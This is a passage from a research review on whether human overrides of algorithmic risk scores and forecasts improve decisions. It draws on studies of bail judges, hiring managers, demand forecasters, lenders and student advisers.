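where ε measures how far the worst-matched pair departs from a fair coin toss. If that pair's odds are 50.1 to 49.9 and there are 100 pairs, the middle part of the formula adds up to 9.5 percentage points to the risk. With exact matches it adds nothing.

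Other problems remain even when the matches are perfect:

- The test needs the outcome for both people in a pair. A hospital can often find out whether a patient it sent home came back, but a court can't find out what a detained defendant would have done.
- The decision must not change the outcome. If the analyst counts an urgent procedure as a bad outcome, and doctors perform more procedures on people who are already in a hospital bed, then admission will seem to have predicted the need for one. Schechtman and colleagues, who adapted the test for student advisers, prove that data on inputs, actions and outcomes alone cannot show that someone targeted help expertly.
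- Something outside X may affect decisions and outcomes without anyone having noticed anything about the case. If one hospital admits more people and also serves a sicker neighbourhood, pairing its patients with another hospital's will produce a positive result.

The outcome measure may also leave out what the person was trying to achieve. A doctor may have an excellent reason to admit patients who have nobody at home to look after them, but if living alone doesn't predict the recorded outcome, those admissions will look like noise in the test. A judge, by contrast, could pass this kind of test by using information that the law excludes. If the police arrest members of one group more readily than others for the same conduct, a judge who relies on group membership will predict new arrests better than X alone does.

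### Information that never changes a decision

Passing the test also doesn't show that overrides help, since the person's information may never change the choice, like the barometer in the umbrella example. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, therefore argue that studies of this kind measure the wrong thing. They propose a quantity called boundary regret, which applies the idea behind Guo and colleagues' measure to single cases. Boundary regret is the best payoff available once the person's opinion is known, minus the payoff from sticking with the model's original choice. It is zero whenever that choice is still the best one.

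One test of the idea used 500 chest X-rays, an existing image classifier and five radiologists from a 2019 study. There were five conditions to detect, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. On average, the radiologists' readings considerably improved the model's forecasts. When false alarms and missed cases counted equally, the threshold for action was a probability of one half. At that threshold, the cases in which a reading improved the forecast tended to be those in which it could also improve the decision, with an average correlation of 0.48.

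When a false alarm was counted as five times as bad as a missed case, the threshold rose to five sixths and the pattern disappeared, although the radiologists, images and model were the same. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the radiologist's reading could not have improved any decision. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, 97% had a boundary regret of zero on average.

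Shah and colleagues had no independent record of who was ill, so they took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth. Some of what a radiologist appears to add may therefore be a habit of reading images that all five share, rather than private information. This doesn't affect their main point, because the thresholds would still have separated good forecasts from useful ones.

### A model that imitates the judge

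Another way to separate the use of X from the use of V is to build a model of the decision-maker. The model uses only the recorded inputs to predict which defendants the judge will release, rather than which will commit misconduct. The analyst ranks defendants by this prediction and releases as many as the judge did. The model reproduces the judge's usual way of weighing X, including any mistakes, but leaves out the judge's mood and most of what the judge knew about each defendant.

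The gap between judge and algorithm then splits into two parts:

judge − algorithm = (imitation − algorithm) + (judge − imitation),

where each term is a misconduct rate at the same release rate. Suppose the algorithm's rate is 15% and the imitation's is 16%. The judge's usual way of weighing X therefore costs one point. If the judge's own rate is 14%, departures from the usual pattern more than made up for it, gaining two points, and private information is the natural explanation. If the judge's rate is 18%, those departures cost two points, and the judge would have done better by being consistent.

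Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, modelled judges' decisions in this way and concluded that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were signal. Angelova and colleagues used the method to compare the more accurate judges in their study with the less accurate ones. They also built a second version that included facts printed on the judges' information sheet but absent from the risk score, such as whether the defendant had a telephone. The second version shows how much of a judge's success or failure comes from responding predictably to those facts.

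The method works only if the imitation captures everything the judge does with X. If a judge reacts to a combination of age and charge that the imitation misses, any benefit will look like private information. Conversely, if homeless defendants tend to have particular criminal records, the imitation may partly reproduce the judge's response to homelessness without having it as an input, and the judge will get too little credit for noticing it. If the analyst first sorts judges by performance, some will be in the top group through luck, and that luck will look like private information if the analyst uses the same cases to compare them with their imitations. As with the other comparisons of misconduct rates, a judge who departs from the usual pattern for a reason unrelated to misconduct will seem to be adding noise.

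### Randomising who sees the score

Researchers can also run an experiment. Schechtman and colleagues credit Imai and colleagues with the first randomised field trial of how a pretrial risk assessment affects judges' decisions. In the simplest design, the judge sees the score in a randomly chosen set of cases. Cases with and without the score then have the same mix of recorded and private facts, so any systematic difference between them comes from showing the score.

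This design avoids part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. With the score, judges release 820 people, and 120 of them commit misconduct. Without it, judges release 780, and 120 of them commit misconduct. Judges with the score release 40 more people with no more misconduct, and nobody has to guess what the detained defendants would have done. But if the first group had 140 cases of misconduct, whether the score helped would depend on whether 40 more releases are worth 20 more cases.

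The trial compares a judge who has the score with one who does not. To find out whether the judge improves on the algorithm, researchers would need either one of the methods above or a third group in which the algorithm decides alone, which few courts would accept. The trial is also reliable only if judges treat cases without a score as they would if no score existed. A judge who sees scores in every other case may soon learn to guess the missing ones, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is.

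A score often comes with a recommendation, which may change behaviour without informing anyone. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it feels safer from blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* analyses the same possibility in theory, treating the recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it. A judge with good private grounds for an override may then decide not to risk it, and an experiment would record agreement with the algorithm. Researchers could separate the recommendation's effect from the score's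 by giving some judges the score alone and others both.

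## What do bail judges add when they override a risk score?

The best-known study of bail judges and algorithms concerns judges who had no machine-learning score to override. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues took 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained an algorithm to predict who would miss a court date, the one risk that state law told judges to consider. The algorithm used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. In a simulation that jailed as many people as the judges had but chose them by predicted risk, missed court dates fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Under harsher assumptions about how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, these gains shrank to 14.4% and 18.5%.

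Much of the gain came from defendants whom the algorithm rated as extremely risky. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. The extra people whom stricter judges detained came from all parts of the risk ranking, not just the top.

A model that imitates the judges, of the kind described earlier, did better than the judges themselves. This weakens the defense a judge could offer for such choices, that the defendants looked different in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a passing mood, or something vivid about the case such as the defendant's appearance, could have moved the judges away from their usual habits. The result describes these departures on average, and some individual ones may still have been well informed.

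Overrides that look like mistakes may come from bad predictions or from different goals. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2024) develops a test to distinguish the two. Suppose a judge releases some defendants with long records, 40% of whom commit misconduct, and detains some with short records, at most 25% of whom would have. If the judge's tolerance for risk doesn't depend on the length of the record, no level of strictness explains both choices. Private information doesn't explain them either, because the rates are for the people the judge chose to release or detain. In New York City, at least 20% of judges failed the test, mostly because of how they treated defendants at the extremes of predicted risk. Replacing judges with an algorithm in the cases where they made such mistakes improved on the existing decisions. A judge who passes may still predict badly,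 because the test detects only mistakes that can't be explained by any preference it allows for.

### Sixty-two judges with a score in front of them

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who saw a risk score in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. When they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges, with a standard error of 0.5. That is a substantial difference, since the average misconduct rate was 15.9%. They estimate that following the algorithm at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

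The judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, and the judges who released more people did not have higher misconduct rates. After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They reported the same shares in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, but the more detailed results come from the 2023 working paper.

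Angelova and colleagues also trained a more flexible machine-learning model on the same inputs as the points-based score, and it lowered the misconduct rate by a further 0.4 percentage points on average. 95% of the judges did worse than this model. The 10% who beat the points-based score were therefore compared with a fairly weak algorithm, and fewer of them might beat a tool built today.

The working paper's most quoted result is that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. This means that the defendants these judges released were riskier than the ones they detained. Judges who decided purely on noise would have matched the random rule, because the people they released would have been as risky as everyone else.

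The estimates vary considerably with the method and the group of defendants:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| More flexible line through the judges' results | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for court shifts | 97% | 41% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Missed hearings only | 76% | 20% |
| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
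| Felony charges only | 78% | 14% |

In every version, most judges did worse than the algorithm. Whether most did worse than chance depends heavily on the analysis.

Another reason to doubt the comparison with chance is that it relies on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone. That would be about 5,565 of the 37,855 defendants. The judges released 31,350 defendants, of whom 15.9%, or about 4,985, committed misconduct. This leaves only 580 among the 6,505 whom the judges detained. But the algorithm would also have detained 2,721 of those 6,505, and when judges released defendants in that high-risk category, 29% committed misconduct. If the 2,721 had committed misconduct at the same rate, they alone would account for about 790 people, more than the estimate allows for all the detained defendants.

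The 14.7% estimate is probably somewhat too low, though the judges may really have detained the safer high-risk defendants and released the more dangerous ones. The two rates are also not perfectly comparable, because only the estimate adjusts for court shifts. The standard error is one percentage point, and a true rate of 15.7% would imply that about 15% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The judges' choices would then be close to random overall. The same doubt applies to the working paper's suggestion that the city could release everybody and have a lower misconduct rate than it had under the judges.

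The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable because the records contain most of the outcomes needed for it. At the judges' average release rate, the algorithm would release almost only low-risk defendants, and the judges released 88% of that group themselves.

### Is it really one judge in ten?

The figure of six judges out of 62 who did better than the algorithm is a statistical estimate, not a direct count. In the raw estimates, about 24% of the judges had lower misconduct rates than the algorithm, but some of them had heard few cases and were probably lucky. Angelova and colleagues used a statistical model to remove the effect of luck. The model assumes that true skill follows a bell curve across judges and that each judge's measured result equals the true value plus random error. They then used the model to estimate the share of judges whose true skill is better than the algorithm's.

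The model assumes that judges' results follow a bell curve. A curve centred on 2.4 points worse than the algorithm, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, has about a tenth of its area on the better side. Because a bell curve always has two tails, the model would estimate that some judges were superior even if none were, although it would estimate fewer if the judges' results were closely bunched. A second method that does not assume a bell curve gave 8%, which is reassuring. But the standard error on the main estimate is 6.1 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from zero to about 22%, or from no judges to 14.

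Angelova and colleagues say that the results for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show how well each one performs. A chief judge who wanted to give the best 10% more freedom would not know whom to choose.

Judges' skill does seem to persist, though. For the 54 judges with enough cases, Angelova and colleagues measured performance in the first and second halves of each judge's caseload. Judges whose first-half performance predicted that they would be one point worse than the algorithm were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half (standard error 0.27). If the differences between judges had been pure luck, performance in the first half would not have predicted performance in the second. This is good evidence that some judges are better than others, but weaker evidence that the best judges are better than the algorithm.

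To study what good judges do, the researchers needed a group of more than six. They called a judge "high-skill" if their model put the probability that the judge was worse than the algorithm below 90%. This standard is generous, since a judge with an 85% chance of being worse would qualify. The group contains 19 judges, nearly a third of the total. Their misconduct rates averaged 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while those of the other 43 averaged 3.5 points above it. Part of that gap is luck, because the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to measure them.

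### What the better judges did with the same sheet

Both groups of judges saw the information sheet described earlier, which gave facts about the defendant that the score left out. A pretrial officer could add warnings to it, such as a threat to a witness or signs of mental illness, and did so in about 10% of cases. In 8% of cases the officer recommended overriding the algorithm, nearly always to detain someone it would have released. Among defendants with similar scores and records, a recommendation to override lowered the chance of release by 21 percentage points with the stronger judges and 24 with the weaker ones. Homelessness lowered it by about 12 and 14 points, respectively.

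The two groups also weighed the recorded inputs almost identically. Being on probation or parole, for instance, counted heavily with both. Imitations of the two groups built from the recorded inputs had nearly the same misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The judges themselves were far apart:

| | Stronger 19 judges | Weaker 43 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the algorithm, in percentage points | −1.5 | +3.5 |
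| Part due to their usual use of recorded inputs | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Part due to departures from that usual pattern | −1.7 | +2.8 |

Angelova and colleagues infer, reasonably but only by eliminating other explanations, that the stronger judges were using private information well and the weaker ones were adding noise. When the researchers added the sheet's extra facts to the imitations, almost nothing changed, and the stronger judges still had an unexplained advantage of 1.7 points. If those judges knew something valuable, it was not in their routine responses to homelessness, a missing telephone number or the officer's warnings. They might have combined the facts more cleverly, or read something useful in the description of the charge that the researchers' categories missed. Some of the advantage is presumably luck from the sorting.

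The weaker and stronger judges treated a few facts differently. An out-of-state address reduced the chance of release by 9 points with the weaker judges and 3 with the stronger ones. The weaker judges also reacted more to a missing telephone number, though that difference could be due to chance, but they gave less weight to a charge of violence against an adult. Angelova and colleagues say that addresses and telephone numbers predict little about misconduct and that violent charges and officers' warnings are better predictors, but their working paper does not include the figures behind this.

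The groups differed more in the conditions they set for release. At the same risk score, weaker judges were 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, which normally requires the defendant to deposit a tenth of the amount. Stronger judges were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Judges setting money bail need private information about how much the defendant can pay, which the sheet did not supply. A judge who guesses wrongly may detain a harmless person over a small sum or release a dangerous one who can pay.

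Money bail also makes it harder to tell when a judge has overridden the algorithm. The study counts defendants as released if they paid bail and as detained if bail was set but never paid. Of the high-risk defendants released against the algorithm's recommendation, 82% had paid bail. In some of these cases, the judge may have set bail expecting the defendant to stay in jail, which would mean the judge agreed with the algorithm even though the data show a lenient override.

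### A shocking case in the same courtroom

Angelova and colleagues also looked for times when judges learned something they should ignore. One example is when a judge hears the case of a defendant arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent felony while free before trial, usually after a different judge granted the release. The event is frightening, but the judge learns very little from it about the next defendant.

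Over the following four shifts, judges' release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points, though the effect had disappeared by the fourth shift. A graph in NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows the weaker judges' release rate dipping by about 12 points in the second shift. The stronger judges showed no clear reaction, but the difference between the groups falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

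Nearly all of the effect fell on non-white defendants, whose release rate dropped by 10 percentage points, while the rate for white defendants barely changed. Most of the additional people detained were ones the algorithm had recommended releasing. Misconduct among those still released stayed about the same, as one would expect if judges had chosen the extra detainees roughly at random. However, the misconduct estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

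The same judge, with the same kinds of defendants, became stricter for a few shifts because of someone else's crime. This is some of the clearest evidence in the study that overrides can add noise, because it doesn't depend on sorting judges by skill or estimating what detained people would have done.

In a survey between May 2021 and January 2022, 28 of the 62 judges rated the importance of 19 factors in deciding whether to set money bail. The stronger judges were 16 percentage points more likely to give above-median weight to private facts such as mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and 19 points less likely to give it to race and gender. These answers fit the pattern of bail and treatment orders. But they come from a few judges describing their own habits, and most people would hesitate to tell a researcher that race matters to them. In the court records, the two groups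 of judges did not differ significantly in how they treated white and non-white defendants once other facts were held constant.

Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, and their defendants' misconduct rates were about 2.5 percentage points worse relative to the algorithm. Experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference.

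### Fairness, elections and blame

The law in this city does not allow judges to give up accuracy for other goals, and on the whole the weaker judges were not giving it up for racial fairness. Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, and about two-thirds of the judges produced a larger racial gap than the algorithm. They also report in the working paper that the more accurate judges were fairer. That relationship holds when judges are divided into the two skill groups, but it nearly disappears when performance is measured on a continuous scale. It is safer to conclude only that the more accurate judges were no less fair.

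When the researchers counted only violent offences, 94% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 91% did worse when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society. So if judges were sacrificing overall accuracy to prevent the worst crimes, perhaps because they care more about violence than about missed hearings, most were not succeeding.

The explanation is stronger at sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several goals. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examines a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing. The score rated young defendants as high-risk because young people reoffend more. Judges often gave them lighter sentences than the score implied, as many people who consider youth a reason for mercy would. Those overrides made sentences follow predicted risk less closely, but they were not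 obviously mistakes.

Judges may also be protecting themselves. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Judges are unlikely to have known less about defendants before the election than after it, so they were probably responding to the political risk of releasing a high-risk defendant.

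A recommendation to release can instead protect a judge, and Albright (2025) attributes the rise in lenient decisions described earlier to this protection. Another version of the paper puts the increase for borderline cases at 50% rather than 30–40%. The size of the effect therefore depends on the analysis, but it is large in both versions.

That other version also finds that recommending leniency widened the gap in treatment between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Albright attributes this to some judges following the recommendations more closely than others. Giving every judge the same advice can still make treatment more unequal if the judges who follow it see a different mix of defendants from those who ignore it.

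### Kentucky and Wisconsin

If most overrides do harm, a court might expect large benefits from a risk score only when its judges follow it. Kentucky is an example of how little can change when they don't. In 2011 the state required judges to consult a risk assessment and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail at first, but releases rose only slightly and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose somewhat. The paper found no change in racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends.

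Stevenson compared outcomes across the state over time and did not check the outcome of each override, so those results do not show whether the judges who returned to their earlier practices had good reasons in individual cases.

The best experimental evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomised whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based score that uses age and criminal history. Their analysis covered 1,891 first arrests. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

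Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues later used the trial to compare decisions by the judge alone, by the judge with the score, and by the score's recommendations alone. They treated cash bail as the strict decision and release on a signed promise as the lenient one. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but the recommendations alone generally did worse than the judge, with or without the score. The system recommended cash bail too often, particularly for non-white arrestees.

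This seems to contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, perhaps partly because the studies make the comparison differently. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release exactly as many people as each judge did. The Wisconsin analysis used the tool's recommendations unchanged, so a tool with a badly chosen cut-off would do worse than the judge even if it ranked defendants better. A county with such a tool could get better results by moving the cut-off, without relying on anything the judge knows.

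The judges also had different opportunities to learn about defendants. The mid-Atlantic judges had generally decided before the hearing, which was held by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. In Wisconsin the judge decided at a first court appearance, which may reveal more about the defendant. The Wisconsin trial also covered one county and far fewer cases, and its few decision-makers may have been unusually good at the job. If roughly one judge in ten can outperform a score, a small court could easily have either one such judge or none.

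## Do hiring managers, lenders and student advisers improve on a score?

A hiring manager with a test score is in much the same position as a bail judge with a risk score. The manager has a ranking of the applicants and has also met them, but nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied how managers used such a score at 15 firms recruiting for the same kind of low-skilled service job. They keep the job confidential but compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests and call-centre work.

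### A test with three colours

Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in work situations. The company that sold the test had matched answers with later job performance, and its algorithm used the most predictive questions to rate each applicant green, yellow or red. About 48% of applicants were rated green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating, but managers also had CVs and interviews and could hire whomever they preferred.

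The main outcome was how long each new worker stayed. Half of those who left did so within about 99 days, and these early departures were expensive because the firms had paid for the workers' first weeks of training. On average, workers rated green stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with the test to people hired in the same month at locations that did not yet have it, after adjusting for lasting differences between locations. Testing increased job tenure by about a quarter. The ratings were therefore useful to at least some managers. But managers made the hiring decisions both before and after the firms introduced the test, so this result doesn't show whether managers improved on the ratings.

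To find that out, Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions. An exception occurs when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. They counted exceptions within pools, where a pool is everyone a manager was considering at one location in one month. The exception rate is

(yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × greens and yellows not hired) / the largest number of exceptions possible.

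Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of three greens, which counts as three exceptions. Hiring both reds and one yellow would have produced 19 exceptions, the most possible, so the manager's exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. Dividing by the maximum keeps managers from seeming to override the score often just because they had few green applicants. The average rate in the study was 22%.

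Among managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people whose job tenure was 6% shorter. The test lengthened tenure by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location one standard deviation above the average.

### Why the pattern points to error or bias

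Hoffman and colleagues use a simple model to separate private information from bias and error. In it, a manager's satisfaction with a hire is

(1 − k)a + kb.

Here a is the worker's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, and k is the weight the manager gives b. For example, b might be a shared hobby or a mistaken belief that the worker is talented. The manager makes more exceptions when k is larger or when they have better information about a.

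If k were zero, managers would make exceptions only when their information justified it. Those who made more exceptions would then be the better-informed ones, and their hires would stay longer. In fact, their hires left sooner, so at least some exceptions must have come from bias or mistakes. The managers may still have known something useful. The study also compared managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer, not with a firm that hired strictly by colour, so a few exceptions might still be better than none.

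The records also left out job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would show an exception that the manager never chose to make. Undesirable workplaces might get many refusals and lose workers quickly. Comparing managers within the same location removes much of this problem. The result also held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where the manager was less likely to have run out of green applicants.

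A manager may also have made exceptions because that month's green applicants were unusually weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants who were passed over one month but started work in a later one. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired as exceptions, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds.

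These differences are smaller than the overall ones, in which greens stayed 11% longer than yellows and about a third longer than reds. The managers may have had some useful information and picked better-than-average reds over worse-than-average greens, but not by enough to make the exceptions worthwhile. However, the overall figures don't adjust for location or date of hire, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable. The passed-over applicants who eventually got jobs may also have been better than those who never did.

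### Were the managers after something other than tenure?

A manager might knowingly hire someone who will leave early but work faster in the meantime. The researchers could check this for about a quarter of the workers, at six firms, using output per hour, such as calls handled or tests marked. Workers hired by managers with high exception rates were no faster. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with 0.11 fewer units an hour, against an average of 8.4, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The estimate is precise enough to rule out any sizeable gain in speed.

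Output per hour doesn't capture everything a firm might want. The study didn't measure courtesy or accuracy, and a call-centre worker can be quick but rude. But the workers did a single task on their own, so a talent for teamwork or leadership, which a manager might hope to spot in an interview, would have helped little.

The same features limit how far the result extends. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks. The managers in this study were recruiters who generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their hunches were wrong. The test is also more than a decade old. A newer tool that draws on more of the application would leave managers with less private information to add, and a recruiter who trusts a good tool may stop looking closely at applicants.

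### Sales forecasts and car parts

Companies that supply goods often start with a computer's forecast of demand, which their planners then adjust for circumstances such as a coming promotion. These adjustments are easier to judge than hiring decisions because there are no selective labels. Anyone can later compare both the original and the adjusted forecast with actual sales to see which was closer.

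Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. A planner who expects a promotion to double sales has a definite reason for a large change, but one who raises a forecast from 100 units to 103 may only be tinkering. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an earlier article on the same research, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) argued that the companies adjusted their forecasts far too often.

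Fildes and colleagues also found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that forecasters were too optimistic. A company could keep much of the benefit of adjustments by asking for better reasons before anyone raises a forecast.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, found that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool at a retailer of replacement car parts reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because a growing product has a short sales history, which is of little use for predicting demand, while a merchant may know why people are starting to buy it. For a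 part that has sold steadily for years, the history already contains most of what the merchant knows.

### A slider for lenders

The strongest evidence that discretion can help comes from a randomised experiment on trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports the experiment, which was run with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers. Credit2B's model, a neural network introduced in 2017, estimated whether a customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. Some suppliers had to follow the recommendation closely, while others could depart from it within limits or with a senior manager's approval.

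At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider set to the recommended credit limit and told them to move it if they had private information about the customer. The other half saw no change. Suppliers with the slider deviated from the recommendations 18% more than the other group, but they did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases.

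Over the next two months, missed payments fell by 13% more for suppliers with the slider than for those without it. Fewer of their debts went to collection agencies, and their customers' scores from a separate credit bureau improved slightly more.

The benefit came mostly from private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Suppliers with the slider did no better on listed companies or on private ones that had such an account. Costello and colleagues infer that the model already used the kind of information these companies make public. Suppliers also departed further from the recommendation when their own files contained comments about the customer, which fits the idea that they were acting on something they had learned.

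One of these comments suggests another explanation. A customer in difficulty promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough" to allow 45 days from the start. A supplier who reads this learns that the customer is more likely to pay than the score implies, but the generous terms are part of the reason. If larger credit limits made customers more loyal, the lending itself, rather than better prediction, would explain some of the fall in missed payments.

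The slider made results worse in one group, customers with several competing suppliers. Their payments and credit scores deteriorated relative to those of customers whose suppliers had no slider. But total orders rose much more for suppliers with the slider, and Costello and colleagues suggest that these suppliers knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. The model's only target was prompt payment, so overrides that look bad by that standard may have been sensible commercial decisions.

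The experiment compares more discretion with less, not a person with a model alone. Even before lenders had the slider, the amount they lent differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. The follow-up was short. The researchers did not register in advance which groups of customers they would examine, although they had reasons from earlier theory and also ran a separate statistical search for subgroups. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

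Later work on small-business loans found a similar pattern. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender. According to their conference slides, it relied on loan officers until 2020, then on an AI model alone, and from mid-2023 on officers who received the model's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the recommendation when they used more "soft" information, and less profit when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. A discussant's slides on the paper list what the officers wrote about, including a firm's prospects, family support and explanations for odd cash flows.

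Car loans are a counterexample. In a randomised experiment, *Rise of the Machines* found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human process did worse as loans became riskier and more complicated, which is where people most often say judgement is needed. The gap was also larger near approval thresholds where underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's, so some of it may be due to incentives rather than poor judgement.

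How a lender asks its staff to use a recommendation may matter too. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of simply accepting them.

### Advisers who can change the outcome

Private information is harder to detect in student advising than in recruitment or lending, because advisers try to change how someone will do, while recruiters and lenders mostly try to predict it. In the advising programme at Georgia State University described earlier, Schechtman and colleagues call an action expertly targeted if it meets three conditions. In one real case, an adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together for a student whose health made long walks difficult. Suppose such a timetable raises the chance of good grades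 from 50% to 70% for a student with this condition, and from 60% to 62% for everyone else.

- The action must help this student, and here it adds 20 percentage points.
- The adviser must be more likely to take it because of something the algorithm lacks, in this case the health condition.
- The action must help more because of that fact, as it does here, since other students gain only 2 points.

If every student gained 20 points from a compact timetable, the university could give one to everybody and would not need an adviser to decide who should get one.

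The programme was part of a randomised trial at 11 institutions. Georgia State assigned 520 students to it and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years the students in the programme had earned more credits and had slightly better grades, and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher. No other institution in the trial found a significant benefit. But the trial tested the programme as a whole, which also gave each adviser about 150 students instead of the university's usual 300 or so. The better results could have come from the extra attention, the software or the advisers' judgement.

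To look at judgement separately, Schechtman and colleagues applied the swap test to 20 kinds of action that advisers recorded, such as correcting a student's timetable or referring them to a careers office. They matched students on their records at entry and used later grades and enrolment as the outcomes. They tested for both positive and negative links, because when an adviser notices that a student is in trouble and steps in, the student often still ends up with worse grades than most.

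Five of the 20 actions passed. Students whose advisers developed a degree plan with them were more likely to have high grades that term, and students who received a recommended timetable were more likely to return the next term. Three actions were associated with lower grades: asking the student to make an appointment, correcting the timetable and warning about progress towards the degree. No adviser action in the first year had a detectable link to whether students were still enrolled or had graduated after four years.

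Advisers' notes help to explain these links. One student was at university mainly because their father wanted it, and the adviser looked for courses that might interest them. Others had earned credits elsewhere that had not reached the university's records. These facts were plausibly both relevant and unavailable to an algorithm. The notes also showed that students who ask for help with next term's timetable usually intend to come back, which is a less interesting reason why recommended timetables predicted enrolment.

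Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were potentially expert, because the five kinds of action that passed the test made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded. This count is generous, since a kind of action can pass when only some of its uses were well aimed.

The recorded inputs in the test also came from the start of each student's time at university, so an adviser who reacted to last term's poor grades could pass the test using only information that a computer could have used too. Advisers' notes gave 166 reasons for asking a student to make an appointment, and 109 of them concerned missed meetings and other signs of low engagement. Software can count missed meetings. The study gives good reason to think that advisers learned useful things, but it doesn't show how much they added to an up-to-date risk score. The researchers did not have access to the scores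 the advisers saw.

### Why some departures work better than others

People improved on the model most clearly when they had a source of information about the case and the model had little data. Suppliers, who dealt with their customers directly, did best with companies that had little public information available, and the merchants did best with products that had little sales history. Knowing a customer for a long time seems less important. Suppliers departed further from the model for newer customers than for older ones, and told Costello and colleagues that they investigate a customer most thoroughly at the beginning, when the model has few past payments to learn from.

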